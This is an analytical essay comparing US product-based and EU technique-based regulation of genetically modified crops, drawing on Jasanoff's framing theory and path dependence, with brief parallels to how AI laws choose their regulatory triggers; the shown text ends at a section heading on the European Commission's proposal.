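# Genetically modified crop rules in the United States and the European Union, and whether AI regulation follows the same path

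## The claim that a framing of risk fixes the form of regulation

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually by adding a gene. Farmers have grown them commercially since the mid-1990s. In 1986 the US government decided to regulate them under existing laws on pesticides, plant pests and food. In 1990 the European Community, which later became the EU, adopted a new directive that covered organisms because of the technique used to make them. Lawmakers now face a similar choice over whether to regulate artificial intelligence systems according to what they do, how they are built, or who builds them. The forty-year record of the crop rules can help show what decides such a choice and how long the decision lasts.

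Maize that carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) produces a protein that kills certain insects. *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany* (Ely, Friedrich and colleagues, 2022) describes how three US agencies share oversight of such a crop. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acts under its pesticide law and the Department of Agriculture under its plant-pest law, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invites the company to a voluntary review before the food goes on sale. Congress wrote none of these laws for genetic engineering. In Europe the same maize needs an authorisation because its developer inserted the gene with a technique that the law lists, but maize bred by ordinary crossing to resist the same insects would not need one.

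Conventional breeders cross plants that can mate with each other and select the best offspring over many generations. Some also use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations in seeds, then keep the few useful plants. Genetic modification, which biologists pioneered in the early 1970s, lets breeders insert a chosen gene from almost any species. A plant with a gene from a species it could not have crossed with is called transgenic. Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which came into use around 2012, cut DNA at a chosen site, and the finished plant may contain no foreign DNA. Some edited plants are indistinguishable from ones a conventional breeder could have produced from chance mutations, so a regulator can identify them as genetically engineered only by looking at the method used to make them.

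### Product, process, programme

Scholars of the split between American and European rules still tend to start from the work of Sheila Jasanoff, who teaches science and technology studies at Harvard. *Product, process, or programme* (Jasanoff, 1995) treated regulation as "a kind of social contract", the terms on which a state and its society accept the costs, risks and benefits of a technology. It compared the United States, Britain and Germany, and found that American institutions had framed biotechnology as a stream of products, British ones as a unique and innovative process, and German ones as a programme that joined science, technology and the state. Jasanoff restated this result in *In the democracies of DNA* (2005).

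Each description of biotechnology raises a different worry. If biotechnology is a stream of products, regulators need to find out whether a particular maize or tomato could hurt somebody, and agencies that already vet pesticides and food can do that. In *Trading Uncertainties*, Jasanoff (2008) traces the American framing to leading molecular biologists, including Nobel laureates, who stressed how precise and predictable genetic engineering was. In Britain, ecologists and environmentalists also took part in the debate, and they raised a wider range of unknowns about what a modified plant might do in a field. Jasanoff thinks the British state was also warier because it pays, through the National Health Service, when an innovation makes people ill. German fears were partly about power. Memories of past collaboration between scientists and the state, along with pressure from the Green Party,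 made a new alliance of science, industry and government look dangerous in itself.

A law can be severe or allow nearly everything, whether it applies because of the method or because of the product. Ely and colleagues note that until the 1990s, Britain was about as permissive towards field trials and food imports as the United States.

In Jasanoff's account, the framing of risk comes mainly from policy institutions and the experts who advise them, and the public often disagreed with both. British shoppers rejected GM food while their government backed it. *Regulatory diversity* (2006), Erik Millstone's review of Jasanoff's work, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that an FDA survey at the end of the Clinton administration found that about 74% of US citizens wanted labels on food with GM ingredients. The administration opposed labels and never published the result. Opinion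 polls can therefore do little to confirm or refute the account. The useful evidence is what officials and their advisers wrote while choosing the rules.

Jasanoff prefers this account because she finds its rivals piecemeal. In *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, she complains that analysts use economics to explain one case, history another and adversarial politics a third, and never arrive at a pattern. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to some of her own work. Her account of Germany relies heavily on history. The Bush administration's restrictions on federal money for embryonic stem cell research fit badly with a country that welcomes new life forms, and she attributed them to the president's need to hold a coalition together.

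Timing is also a problem for this claim, because Europe has not always been more cautious than the United States. Jasanoff herself points out that European countries were markedly slower to regulate airborne lead and chlorofluorocarbons. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, builds on this kind of observation and attributes the split over GM crops to recent changes in European risk politics. If that is right, Europe might have regulated the same crops differently had they arrived fifteen years earlier.

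### Framing, imaginary and co-production

A framing is a way of describing a problem that determines what counts as the risk, who is responsible and what would be a remedy. Jasanoff stresses that a framing excludes parts of a problem as well as organizing it, since people make a problem manageable by leaving things out. If people frame GM crops as products, for example, they overlook a farmer's dependence on one seed company, because that dependence is not a property of the seed.

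A sociotechnical imaginary is larger and vaguer. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 in a study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They tied it to nations and their technological projects at the time (Nerlich 2015), but Jasanoff later broadened it. *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, quotes her 2015 definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Companies, foundations and campaign groups can also hold one, according to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*. One person's vision becomes an imaginary only when other people adopt it and start working towards it.

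*The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, by the same Harvard group, describes imaginaries as less explicit than problem frames and less tied to a single issue. The American view that innovation drives progress and that citizens are eager consumers of its products is an imaginary. "A GM tomato is a tomato with a new trait" is a framing that fits within it. Although the definition refers to desirable futures, institutions can equally organise around a future they fear, as German ones did.

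Co-production is the claim that knowledge about nature or technology and the social order that governs it come into being together. Jasanoff (2004) presents it in *States of Knowledge* as an alternative to two simpler accounts, that science only reports the facts and politics follows, and that science only serves political interests. "Substantial equivalence", the phrase regulators used for a GM food being comparable to its conventional counterpart, is a good example. Calling a food substantially equivalent describes its composition and also decides how much testing a company must do. According to Millstone, American regulators took equivalence as enough to conclude that a food presented no problem, whereas European regulators came to treat it as only the starting point of an assessment.

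### What brings a thing under a rule

"Product", "process" and "programme" are ways of framing a technology. A law needs something narrower, a trigger, which is the fact that brings a thing under the rule. At least four kinds of fact could serve as the trigger.

| Trigger | Crop example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The finished thing or its use | US pesticide law covers a maize plant that makes its own insecticide | The EU AI Act places duties on software that screens job applicants |
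| The method of making it | The European directive of 1990 lists techniques of genetic modification | Duties begin once a developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model |
| The maker | Under a German law of 2004, farmers who grow GM crops must pay neighbours whose fields they contaminate | US state laws put heavier duties on developers whose revenue exceeds a set amount |
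| The wider programme | A 2015 EU directive lets governments restrict GM cultivation over land use or socioeconomic effects | Hypothetical: a law that makes a national plan to build more capable AI subject to a vote in parliament |

Some of these examples fit better than others. The German farmer pays because he grows GM seed, so the rule still depends on how the seed was made, and a small farm owes the same as a large one. A trigger based on company size fits AI law much better. The 2015 directive also applies only to GM organisms, so land use is more a ground for restricting a crop than a trigger in the strict sense. In AI law, the number of operations used in training is a fact about method, but lawmakers care about it mostly as a proxy for what the finished model can do.

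The poor fit of the programme row points to a weakness in the scheme. Jasanoff describes three framings that produced only two triggers for regulation. She wrote in 2008 that Germany had adopted the process frame along with Britain and the European Commission, and had then gone further, but German and British law both applied to genetically modified organisms.

### Three claims that evidence could refute

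"Framing fixes form" is too loose to test as it stands because it contains three claims, and a person could accept one and reject the others.

**(a) The framing selects the trigger when lawmakers first write the rule.** If so, the framing should exist before the draft, and lawmakers who share a framing should tend to choose the same trigger. Evidence against the claim would be a trigger that lawmakers chose for another reason, such as which statutes were available or which ministry was put in charge. The German case already weakens the claim, since a distinctive framing there did not produce a distinctive trigger. Ely and colleagues report that at the end of the 1980s a court in Hesse ruled that industrial production with biotechnology required specific legislation. The Genetic Engineering Law came into force in 1990. Germans may have wanted a special law because of how they saw the technology,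 but after that ruling their industry needed one anyway. *Ideas, interests, and state policy*, a study of US and EU biotechnology policy, proposes instead that the structure of political institutions favours certain policymakers, whose ideas then win. On that view, putting a different department in charge could have led to a different law even if the national culture had been the same.

**(b) The form then outlasts changes in the framing.** A legislature that changed its view of the technology and promptly rewrote the trigger to match would be evidence against this. Long survival proves little, since a rule may last because everybody still sees the technology the same way. Ely and colleagues studied the three countries from 1986 to January 2021, using legal texts, policy documents and 57 interviews. They found that the American approach to the safety of GM crops had stayed largely the same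 from Reagan to Trump, which they call a form of "lock-in". But most of those administrations also kept describing GM crops as products, so the American record is weaker support for the claim than it looks.

In the same study, Ely and colleagues conclude that the three countries do not have fixed regulatory cultures, and that each has mixed product, process and programme elements at different times. These shifts happened without any evident change in what Jasanoff calls civic epistemology, a public's settled expectations about how the state should justify its claims to knowledge. This suggests that something other than culture changed the rules. Ely and colleagues point to new legislation and Brexit, which created openings for change, and to court rulings that closed off others. Jasanoff herself denied in 2008 that national histories of regulation show "rigid path dependency", so the strong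 version of the claim belongs more to people who borrow her scheme than to her.

**(c) Jurisdictions with different framings keep regulating differently.** Convergence between places that still see the technology differently would count against this claim. Scholars disagree about whether it has happened. Millstone (2006) read Jasanoff's analysis as making convergence improbable, and Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, still described two distinct paradigms. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2026), in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*, argue that the two systems have grown more alike over time. Even Jasanoff noted in 2005 that the EU had partly moved away from its process-based approach of 1990. The United States has also moved somewhat, with a 2018 federal food-labelling standard that defines "bioengineered" food partly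 by laboratory technique, although the standard doesn't affect whether a crop passes safety review.

Much of this disagreement is about what to compare. Two systems can allow the same plants onto the market for different reasons, one because the plants look harmless and the other because legislators have exempted them from a rule about how plants are made. Their outcomes have then converged, even though their forms of regulation still differ. Because the claim is about form, the relevant comparison is what triggers a safety review in each system.

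### Lock-in without an imaginary

Political scientists have a general theory of why rules persist that does not require a shared vision of the future. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that political choices often reinforce themselves, because each step down a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than turning back. A small event can decide among many possible outcomes early on, and reversing the result later can be almost impossible. For example, people invest in becoming good pirates where institutions reward piracy. Pierson takes this example from the economist Douglass North, and the Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes it.

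Pierson gives four reasons why politics is especially prone to path dependence. People have to act together to change anything, and there are many institutions. Those who hold authority can use it to increase their advantage. Politics is also so complex and opaque that it is hard to see when a policy has gone wrong or who is at fault.

The most obvious way a framing of risk could fix the form of crop regulation is through statute, which stays in force until there are enough votes to change it. In the EU, changing it requires member governments and the European Parliament to agree on a proposal from the Commission.

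Courts and agency mandates together help keep regulation tied to existing law. American agencies must be able to defend their decisions against lawsuits from industry and campaigners, so they keep to what their statutes plainly cover. An EPA scientist told researchers in 2004 that the job was like fitting "a square peg into a round hole", because Congress had written the agency's laws for conventional chemical pesticides. The agency still applied them because they were the laws it had. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited organisms fell under the existing GM directive. This kept the old trigger for regulation in place for a technology that barely existed when legislators wrote the directive.

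Financial interests may also help keep a rule in place. Millstone recounts that after Europe introduced labels in 1997, shoppers avoided the labelled products, shops refused to stock them, and manufacturers had to switch to non-GM ingredients. A company that has paid for a separate supply chain has some reason to defend the rule that makes the separation worthwhile. Companies that dislike a rule may also learn not to seek changes to it. The biotechnology industry asked for a review of the 1990 directive in the hope of looser requirements, but the law that replaced it in 2001 was markedly tighter.

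The effect of trade is less clear, because it could as easily bring the two systems together as keep them apart. Exporters who have adapted to a foreign rule may want it to stay the same, and a government that has defended its system in a trade dispute will be embarrassed to abandon it. But trade also gives each side a reason to press the other to change.

Britain's departure from the EU comes close to a test of whether these mechanisms, rather than a shared vision, hold regulation in place, because it removed one of them. In 2019 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, promised to free British bioscience from rules against genetic modification, but EU law still bound the country. The transition period ended with 2020, and on 7 January 2021 the government opened a consultation on taking some gene-edited organisms out of the GM rules. Ministers had changed their framing well before then, but the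 form of regulation could begin to change only once EU law no longer bound the country, as we would expect if statutes and courts had locked it in. This is only one case, however, and the party that wanted looser rules also carried out Brexit.

### Cause and effect

Jasanoff presents co-production as an idiom, not a causal theory. She disclaims any predictive power for it and writes that it "begs for illustration rather than proof". This makes her account hard to use for predicting what AI rules will look like. If knowledge and social order make each other, we should expect to find a product framing alongside a product-based law, but we should expect the same of almost any pairing of framing and law that had been around long enough to settle.

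At least three causal explanations fit the American case. Officials may have seen biotechnology as a set of products and chosen laws to match. A political culture that trusts markets may instead have produced both the framing and the choice of laws, with neither causing the other. Jasanoff's wording suggests this second explanation, since she writes that the product framing "reflected and reinforced" an older American view of technology and nature. Or the government may have used existing statutes because they were convenient, and officials then learned to describe the risk in those statutes' terms, just as an agency with only a pesticide law will eventually see mostly pesticide risks.

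Evidence that officials committed to a framing of risk before anyone had proposed a legal form would support the claim that framing determines form. So would a case where a government came to see the technology in a new way and wrote a new statute, even though an old one would have served. If the legal form came first and the justification afterwards, convenience looks like the better explanation. A match between framing and form is consistent with both explanations.

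## The US decision of 1986 to regulate GM crops as products

The earliest American rules on genetic engineering covered research because it used a particular method, recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different sources. Some of the biologists who pioneered the method soon began to worry about what their experiments might produce, and a group of prominent researchers called for a temporary halt to certain experiments. In 1975 more than 100 scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to do the research safely, according to *A call for congressional action* (2025), a policy brief on US biotechnology law. A year later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines.

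Every institution that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, which matched experiments to levels of physical containment. NIH's director had to approve each experiment of a few kinds, including the release of an engineered organism outdoors, but breeders who used radiation to mutate seeds did not need this approval.

The strictness of the NIH guidelines had little to do with evidence of harm. Fogleman (1987) reports in *Regulating Science* that NIH told the scientists who drafted them to show that they were willing to regulate themselves and were not self-interested. The biochemist Paul Berg had told the Asilomar meeting that if scientists did not impose rules on themselves, somebody else would. Once specialists in infectious disease joined the discussion, it became clear that the biochemists and geneticists had overstated the risks, and NIH gradually relaxed the guidelines. Some members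 of the public, however, suspected that scientists with lucrative industry deals were hiding the danger.

The United States therefore began with a process-based rule, despite a political culture that favours markets. Jasanoff writes that the product framing took hold in the 1980s. If she is right, events between 1976 and 1986 matter at least as much as the older American attitudes she describes. One change was that investment grew after the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. Companies soon asked to test engineered microbes and plants outdoors, but the federal government had no unified way to answer them. The NIH guidelines dealt mainly with laboratories and did not bind companies that took no federal money.

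### The working group's reasons

In the spring of 1984 the Reagan administration set up a working group of federal agencies under a White House cabinet council. The group published its proposal on 31 December that year, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy published the final version on 26 June 1986 as the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. The framework, which Congress never voted on, is a policy statement on which agency would use which existing law.

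The officials who wrote the 1986 policy described the new techniques as "an extension of traditional manipulations" that could make similar or identical products with greater precision. They wanted regulation that protected health and the environment but was flexible enough not to hold back an "infant industry". They relied on existing laws partly because these could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than a new law could. A single statute would also have been hard to design, since companies were using genetic engineering to make vaccines, foods and pesticides, which different agencies already regulated.

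These practical reasons would have applied even if officials had thought the techniques dangerous, so the 1986 text does not clearly prove that framing determined the legal form. But framing did shape the working group's question, which was whether the laws that covered products of older techniques were adequate for products of the new ones. This wording already assumed a focus on products. Scientists had also been lowering their estimates of the risks since the late 1970s, well before anyone in the White House proposed a legal form. Jasanoff's explanation depends on this order of events.

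The agencies did not all share this framing. In the 1984 proposal, the FDA intended to treat engineered products like any others. The EPA proposed a process-based approach to engineered microbial pesticides but abandoned it in 1986, according to Hoffmann (1989), in *The Biotechnology Revolution and Its Regulatory Evolution*. Its replacement had two levels of review, with the lighter one for microbes that posed less risk. The disagreement continued after publication. When the EPA drafted rules for engineered microbes under its chemicals law, other agencies asked the White House budget office to block them, and by 1989 the committee meant to coordinate the agencies had stopped functioning. If the EPA had been in charge, the American rules might have had an openly process-based trigger from the start. This fits the rival view that political institutions decide whose ideas win.

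Representative Fuqua introduced a process-based alternative in Congress in 1986. His bill would have required a permit to use any genetically engineered organism in commerce, manufacturing or the environment, but it made little progress.

Fogleman instead objected that Congress had written these laws for finished products, whereas a field trial is research. An agency had to judge whether an experiment's risks were unreasonable before the experiment could reveal them. She wanted Congress to put a single agency in charge of biotechnology research.

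The lawyer Emily Marden sums up federal policy since the 1980s in three principles: regulate the product, presume that genetic modification carries low risk, and use existing law. A government can adopt one of these without the others, though people often treat them as one. Congress could have regulated products through a new statute triggered by risky traits. An agency can also use an existing statute to single out engineered plants, as the Department of Agriculture (USDA) soon did.

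### A revolution that needed no new rules

Six days before the framework appeared, the White House said biotechnology would probably become "a major industrial force". In the statement, held by the Reagan Library, it called the United States the world leader in the field and presented the framework as a way to make American companies more competitive abroad. The framework treats the same techniques as a refinement of what breeders and brewers had always done.

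Jasanoff describes a paradox that she finds well beyond the United States. Governments and companies promoted biotechnology as a distinctive sector with its own means of production and its own kind of property, patents on life. When they discussed regulation, they described the same technology as one more small step in humanity's long effort to make nature more productive. For example, a company that wants a patent has to argue that its organism is new, but it also has an interest in telling regulators that the organism is much like existing ones.

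Patenting a plant as new need not contradict treating it as no more dangerous than other plants. The officials of 1986 argued that the techniques were commercially exciting because they were more precise. Jasanoff's better point is that product-by-product review leaves out broader questions. Citizens who believed the talk of a revolution wanted to discuss what it was for and who would be accountable for it, but an agency doesn't consider those questions when it checks one tomato for toxins.

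### Scientific backing after the fact

The National Academy of Sciences published a report on engineered organisms in 1987, and its operating arm, the National Research Council, published another in 1989. Both came after the 1986 decision, but they gave it scientific authority that the White House could not provide by itself.

According to Conko, Kershen and colleagues (2016), the Academy held that the risk of releasing an organism depends on the organism and where it is released, so regulators should look at the product and not at how it was made. Before a field trial, they should ask how familiar the plant's traits and the test site are, whether the experimenters can confine the plant, and how much harm it would probably do if it escaped. Conko, Kershen and colleagues trace the product principle to the Academy's 1987 report and base their own proposal on its 1989 report.

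The scientific case rests on a comparison with older breeding methods. Breeders have long crossed crops with wild relatives, some of which produce toxins, and each cross brings in many unknown genes along with the wanted one. They have also made more than 3,000 plant varieties with radiation or mutagenic chemicals. Genetic engineers usually move one gene whose function they know. Conko and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to require special approval only for the more precise method if the cruder ones have a good safety record without it.

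In February 1992 the White House turned this into general guidance for the agencies. The guidance said that oversight should depend on the risk of introducing an organism, not on the technique used to modify it. Agencies were to step in only where the risk was unreasonable.

### One maize plant and three agencies

Maize that makes its own Bt insecticide shows how the old statutes work together. Companies commonly insert the insecticide gene using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that transfers some of its own DNA into plants. They may also add DNA from the cauliflower mosaic virus to switch the gene on. USDA lists both the bacterium and the virus as plant pests.

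USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) therefore gets involved before the first field trial. The 1986 framework introduced the term "regulated article" for an engineered organism that contains genetic material from a plant pest, and USDA wrote the detailed rule in 1987. The company may not ship the maize or plant it outdoors until APHIS has reviewed it. The reviewers check that the inserted DNA has not turned the maize into a pest.

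The 1986 chart of responsibilities assigned plants to the USDA, with the FDA involved where people would eat them, and pesticidal microbes to the EPA. The EPA later extended its role to plants by developing the concept of a "plant-incorporated protectant", meaning a substance that a plant makes to protect itself from pests, together with the genetic material needed to make it. In Bt maize, the protectant is the insecticidal protein and its gene.

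The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products* (2016) explains what the company must do next. If its trials cover more than ten acres in total, it normally needs an experimental use permit. To sell the seed, it needs a pesticide registration, which requires that the benefits of using the pesticide outweigh the risks. The EPA must also either limit how much of the protein may remain in food or decide that no limit is necessary. It can do either only if it is reasonably certain that people's total exposure will cause no harm.

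The FDA regulates the rest of the kernel. Under food law, a company needs approval for a new additive unless the substance is generally recognised as safe. Pesticides are exempt from this requirement because the EPA handles them. The FDA can also remove food from the market if it contains something that may injure people. In 1992 the agency published a policy explaining how these provisions applied to foods from new plant varieties, including engineered crops, and it later set up the voluntary consultation. In a consultation, the company and the agency discuss whether any new protein could be toxic or cause allergies, and whether the plant's natural toxins or nutrients have changed. As far as the FDA knows, every engineered food crop has gone through this consultation or another review before being marketed.

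US policy presumes that GM crops are low risk, but agencies have still done a good deal of reviewing. Between 1995 and 2024 the FDA held consultations on 81 insect-resistant and 99 herbicide-tolerant crops, and *A call for congressional action* criticizes the agency for doing little to shorten the process for traits it had already seen dozens of times. The developers of a virus-resistant papaya applied for field trials in 1991, and the three agencies finished reviewing it in 1997, according to *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* (2026) by NSCEB, a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security.

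### Where the method still decides

In 2016 the White House repeated that the American rules depend on what a product is and how it is used, and that the method of making it does not trigger them. But the same document used method to define which products the policy covered. A footnote defines biotechnology products as those developed through genetic engineering or other targeted manipulation of an organism's genetic information.

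A fairer test is to compare two maize plants with the same resistance to insects, one engineered and the other bred by ordinary crossing.

| Agency | Engineered maize | Maize from ordinary crossing |
|---|---|---|
| USDA | Goes through APHIS if the donor, recipient or vector is a plant pest | No review under the 1987 rule |
| EPA | The company registers the insecticidal substance | No registration |
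| FDA | General food law, plus a customary consultation | General food law |

The FDA comes closest to the stated principle, since the same food law covers both plants. But Hoffmann notes that under the agency's 1986 policy, a food substance could lose its status as generally recognised as safe solely because a company had made it with new technology.

USDA departs furthest from the principle of regulating GM crops as products. Its 1987 rule applies only if an organism was engineered and a plant pest was the donor of the DNA, the recipient, or the vector that carried the DNA in. Conko and colleagues point out that all crops contain sequences they picked up naturally from plant pathogens, yet farmers don't need permits because of those sequences. They also consider it scientifically indefensible to suppose that a fragment of a pest's DNA would do what the whole pest does.

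The rule missed plants for equally odd reasons. A company could stay outside it, whatever trait it had added, if it did not use *Agrobacterium*, the virus sequence or any other pest DNA. The trade magazine Seed World reported on an analysis of 26 inquiries, sent over 20 years, in which developers had asked USDA whether the rules covered their plants. USDA decided that only four were regulated. According to the analysis, the American system was failing to oversee new kinds of product while overregulating crops with a long safety record.

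The statute is the best explanation for such a strange trigger. Congress had given USDA authority over plant pests, so to review engineered crops before anyone planted them, the department had to find a pest in them. USDA officials evidently wanted that review because they thought engineering raised a question that ordinary breeding did not, even as the White House was telling the public that the two differed only in precision. USDA replaced the rule in 2020, but a federal court threw out the replacement in December 2024.

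The pesticide law administered by the EPA covers any substance intended to repel or destroy a pest, and all plants make some. By one estimate that Conko and colleagues cite, about 99.99% of the pesticidal substances in the human diet occur naturally. Applied literally, the law would have made many conventional plant breeders pesticide manufacturers. To make this product-based law workable, the EPA added a test based on method, requiring registration only where someone had introduced or enhanced the substance with recombinant DNA.

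Some results were absurd. The EPA proposed a pesticide label for a virus-resistant plum that listed the inserted gene as the active ingredient, at 0.0002% of the weight, and the remaining 99.9998% as "other ingredients". In 2013 the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred paid a $34,000 fine after 740 metric tons of its maize seed reached the border without the notice required for pesticide imports.

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens conclude that US regulation is product-based in principle but largely process-based in practice. The most vocal proponents of this view tend to want less regulation. Conko worked at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and his co-author Henry Miller had been the FDA commissioner's special assistant for biotechnology in the late 1980s. NSCEB, which lists process-based triggers among its "regulatory roadblocks", also wants a faster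 system. But anyone can check their description of the USDA and EPA rules against the wording. Other writers classify the United States by its declared principle. *An Outlook on Global Regulatory Landscape for Genome-Edited Crops*, a 2021 review, still lists it among the countries with product-based systems.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Jennifer Kuzma, who studies the governance of genetic engineering, argued in *Nature* in 2016 that setting product against process is "neither logical nor scientific". A product's traits depend partly on how it is made. In human gene therapy, for example, new ways of delivering genes have removed the need for potentially harmful viruses. Regulators already act as if the method matters, since USDA asks applicants to detail the molecular biology they used. Kuzma also noticed that some developers who once said the method was irrelevant were now asking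 for lighter regulation because their methods had improved. In excerpts republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, she asked both camps to be open about the viewpoints behind the debate and to stop presenting product-based regulation as the only scientific option.

Her hardest question for supporters of the product principle is how regulators would apply it. If the method used to make a crop is irrelevant, regulators must treat engineered and conventional crops alike. They would have to review all of them, which she considers impractical, or none, which she considers unwise because some could do harm.

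Tagliabue (2017), in *Product, not process!*, answers Kuzma with an imaginary conversation in a food laboratory. The social scientist's lines are quotations from Kuzma, and Tagliabue invented everyone else's, so the format is set up for her to lose. Some of the replies are still good. The gene therapy example comes from medicine, and he challenges her to name a crop breeding technique that is unsafe in itself. The laboratory's director lists some harmful plants, including a toxic potato called Lenape and a celery that gave people rashes. The social scientist takes them as proof that some methods need stricter rules, then learns that they all came from conventional breeding. Tagliabue also describes herbicide-tolerant crops that companies developed through mutation and sold without the reviews that an engineered crop with the same trait would have faced.

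In response to Kuzma's dilemma, he accepts that regulators should check every new variety. Canada's system suggests that something like this is possible. According to Conko and colleagues, Canada is the only country with a truly product-focused system, and the only one that has seen a need for rules on mutant varieties and wide crosses as well as engineered plants. Kuzma's word "impractical" therefore looks too strong. But the Canadian example is also a problem for anyone who supports the product principle mainly in the hope of less regulation. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics*, another defence of the principle, concedes that a government could adopt product-based rules that are stricter than its current ones.

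The method used to make a crop can still be a useful clue for regulators. Engineers can give maize a bacterial protein that no breeder could have crossed into it, so a regulator has some reason to look at an engineered plant. Defenders of the product principle would reply that the regulator should then check directly whether the protein is new to the crop. The method also becomes less informative as engineers learn to make small changes that breeders could have found. Gould, Amasino and colleagues (2022), in *Toward product-based regulation of crops*, accept that treating engineered crops separately once made some sense but consider process-based approaches "no longer fit for purpose".

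Part of the confusion comes from using one label for both how regulators decide which plants to review and what they examine during the review. *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* points out that the EU considers how a plant was made only when deciding whether to review it. European assessors then study the plant itself, much as American ones do. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, a comparison of regulatory systems that draws on interviews with regulators, finds neither kind of trigger generally better and concludes that the exact definitions matter more than the choice between them. Under the American definitions, a company could avoid USDA's review by leaving out the pest DNA. European law named the techniques of genetic modification, so a company that used one of them could not avoid the rules by choosing a different source of DNA.

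## The European directive of 1990 and its trigger by technique

On 23 April 1990 the Council of the European Communities, in which the twelve member governments voted, adopted *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* on the deliberate release of GMOs. As a directive, it set goals, and each member state had until October 1991 to pass its own law to meet them. "Deliberate release" meant putting an organism into the environment without barriers to contain it, so the directive covered a small experimental plot of modified maize as well as the sale of modified maize seed across Europe. A second directive, adopted the same day, covered engineered microbes in laboratories and factories.

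### Three lists of techniques

The Council defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating ...". That phrase leaves much open to dispute, so an annex sorted techniques into three lists.

| Technique | Legal result |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA carried in by a vector; direct injection of heritable material; cell fusion by methods that do not occur naturally | A GMO, and the directive applies |
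| In vitro fertilisation; natural processes by which microbes exchange DNA; multiplying a plant's sets of chromosomes | Not a GMO |
| Mutagenesis; fusion of plant cells where traditional breeding could also produce the resulting plant | A GMO, but exempt |

The first list was open-ended, so the law could cover a new technique that the list did not name. The exemptions in the last row did not apply if a breeder started from a plant that was already a GMO.

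The annex exempts "mutagenesis" without describing it. According to *The definition of a GMM/GMO in European legislation*, a history by Belgium's biosafety service, this covered organisms that breeders had mutated with radiation or chemicals. The Council explained that some techniques had long been in conventional use and had a "long safety record". Irradiating seeds therefore counts as genetic modification in European law, but a breeder needs no consent to plant the result.

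So even this law did not depend on technique alone. A technique's safety record is the record of the plants it produced, so the Council relied on evidence about products when it listed methods. The exemption for fused plant cells depends more directly on the product. It turns on whether ordinary breeding could have produced the same plant, which a regulator can judge only by considering the plant itself. The exemption for mutagenesis, however, does not require regulators to consider the individual plant, so it covers even the herbicide-tolerant mutants that Tagliabue describes.

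Newer techniques had no easy way to get the same treatment. Once a national authority had enough experience with a type of GMO, it could ask the Commission, the Community's executive, for a simpler procedure for field trials, but the organisms would stay under the directive. The Commission's 1988 draft would have let it add or delete techniques to keep up with technical progress, according to Schmid (1989), *Report drawn up on behalf of the Committee on the Environment*, a European Parliament document that sets out the draft beside the committee's amendments. Under the adopted text, the Commission could update only the annexes on what information companies had to supply. Changing the list of techniques would take new legislation, which is one reason the trigger lasted so long.

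### Consent before planting

A company that wants to test an insect-resistant maize in France, for example, must first send the French authority a technical dossier and its own evaluation of the risks. The standard questions cover how the company built the inserted gene, whether the maize could pass it to other plants, which protected areas lie nearby, and how staff would deal with an unexpected spread. The authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for more information or consulting the public. Each country may choose whether to hold a public consultation. The company needs written consent before planting, even if the deadline passes without a reply. Other countries receive a summary and may comment, but France decides.

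Each release gets its own risk assessment. The Commission explained in 1988 that there was too little experience of such releases to propose general guidelines. The Council added a "step by step" principle, under which a company gradually reduces containment and increases the scale of its trials. It may take the next step only if the evaluation of earlier ones indicates that the next step is safe.

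When the company wants to sell the maize, other governments gain real power over the decision. The company applies in the country where it plans to sell first. That country's authority has 90 days to reject the application or send it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. The Commission then forwards the dossier to every member state, and each has 60 days to object, with reasons. If none objects, the first country gives its consent, and farmers can grow the maize anywhere in the Community, subject to the conditions of that consent. An unopposed product could be approved in about five months, not counting the time the company spent answering questions.

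If even one country objects and the countries cannot settle the matter among themselves within the 60 days, the Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of national representatives, whose votes are weighted by country size. If the committee doesn't support the draft, the draft goes to the Council. If the Council doesn't act within three months, the Commission adopts its own proposal. An overruled government may not ban the product, but it can restrict it provisionally if it has "justifiable reasons" to think it dangerous. The Community must then rule on the restriction within three months.

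Levidow, Carr and Wield, who studied the directive at the Open University, found that every marketing application had gone through this procedure, which the drafters presumably meant for occasional disagreements. One application was for an oilseed rape that could survive a herbicide. Britain recommended approval, but other countries objected that the gene might spread and create weeds that the herbicide could not kill. British regulators replied that this would do no harm because farmers could use other herbicides. France's advisers thought the same kind of plant raised unknowns about "socioeconomic consequences" and wanted to approve it for only five years, with compulsory monitoring.

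These regulators were applying the same law to much the same plant, but they disagreed because the directive required governments to prevent "adverse effects" on health and the environment without defining the term. Some governments counted only the direct effects of the plant, while others also counted changes in how farmers would control weeds. It was also unclear whether commercial growing was the last of the "steps" or a very large experiment.

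### Why the Commission proposed a special law

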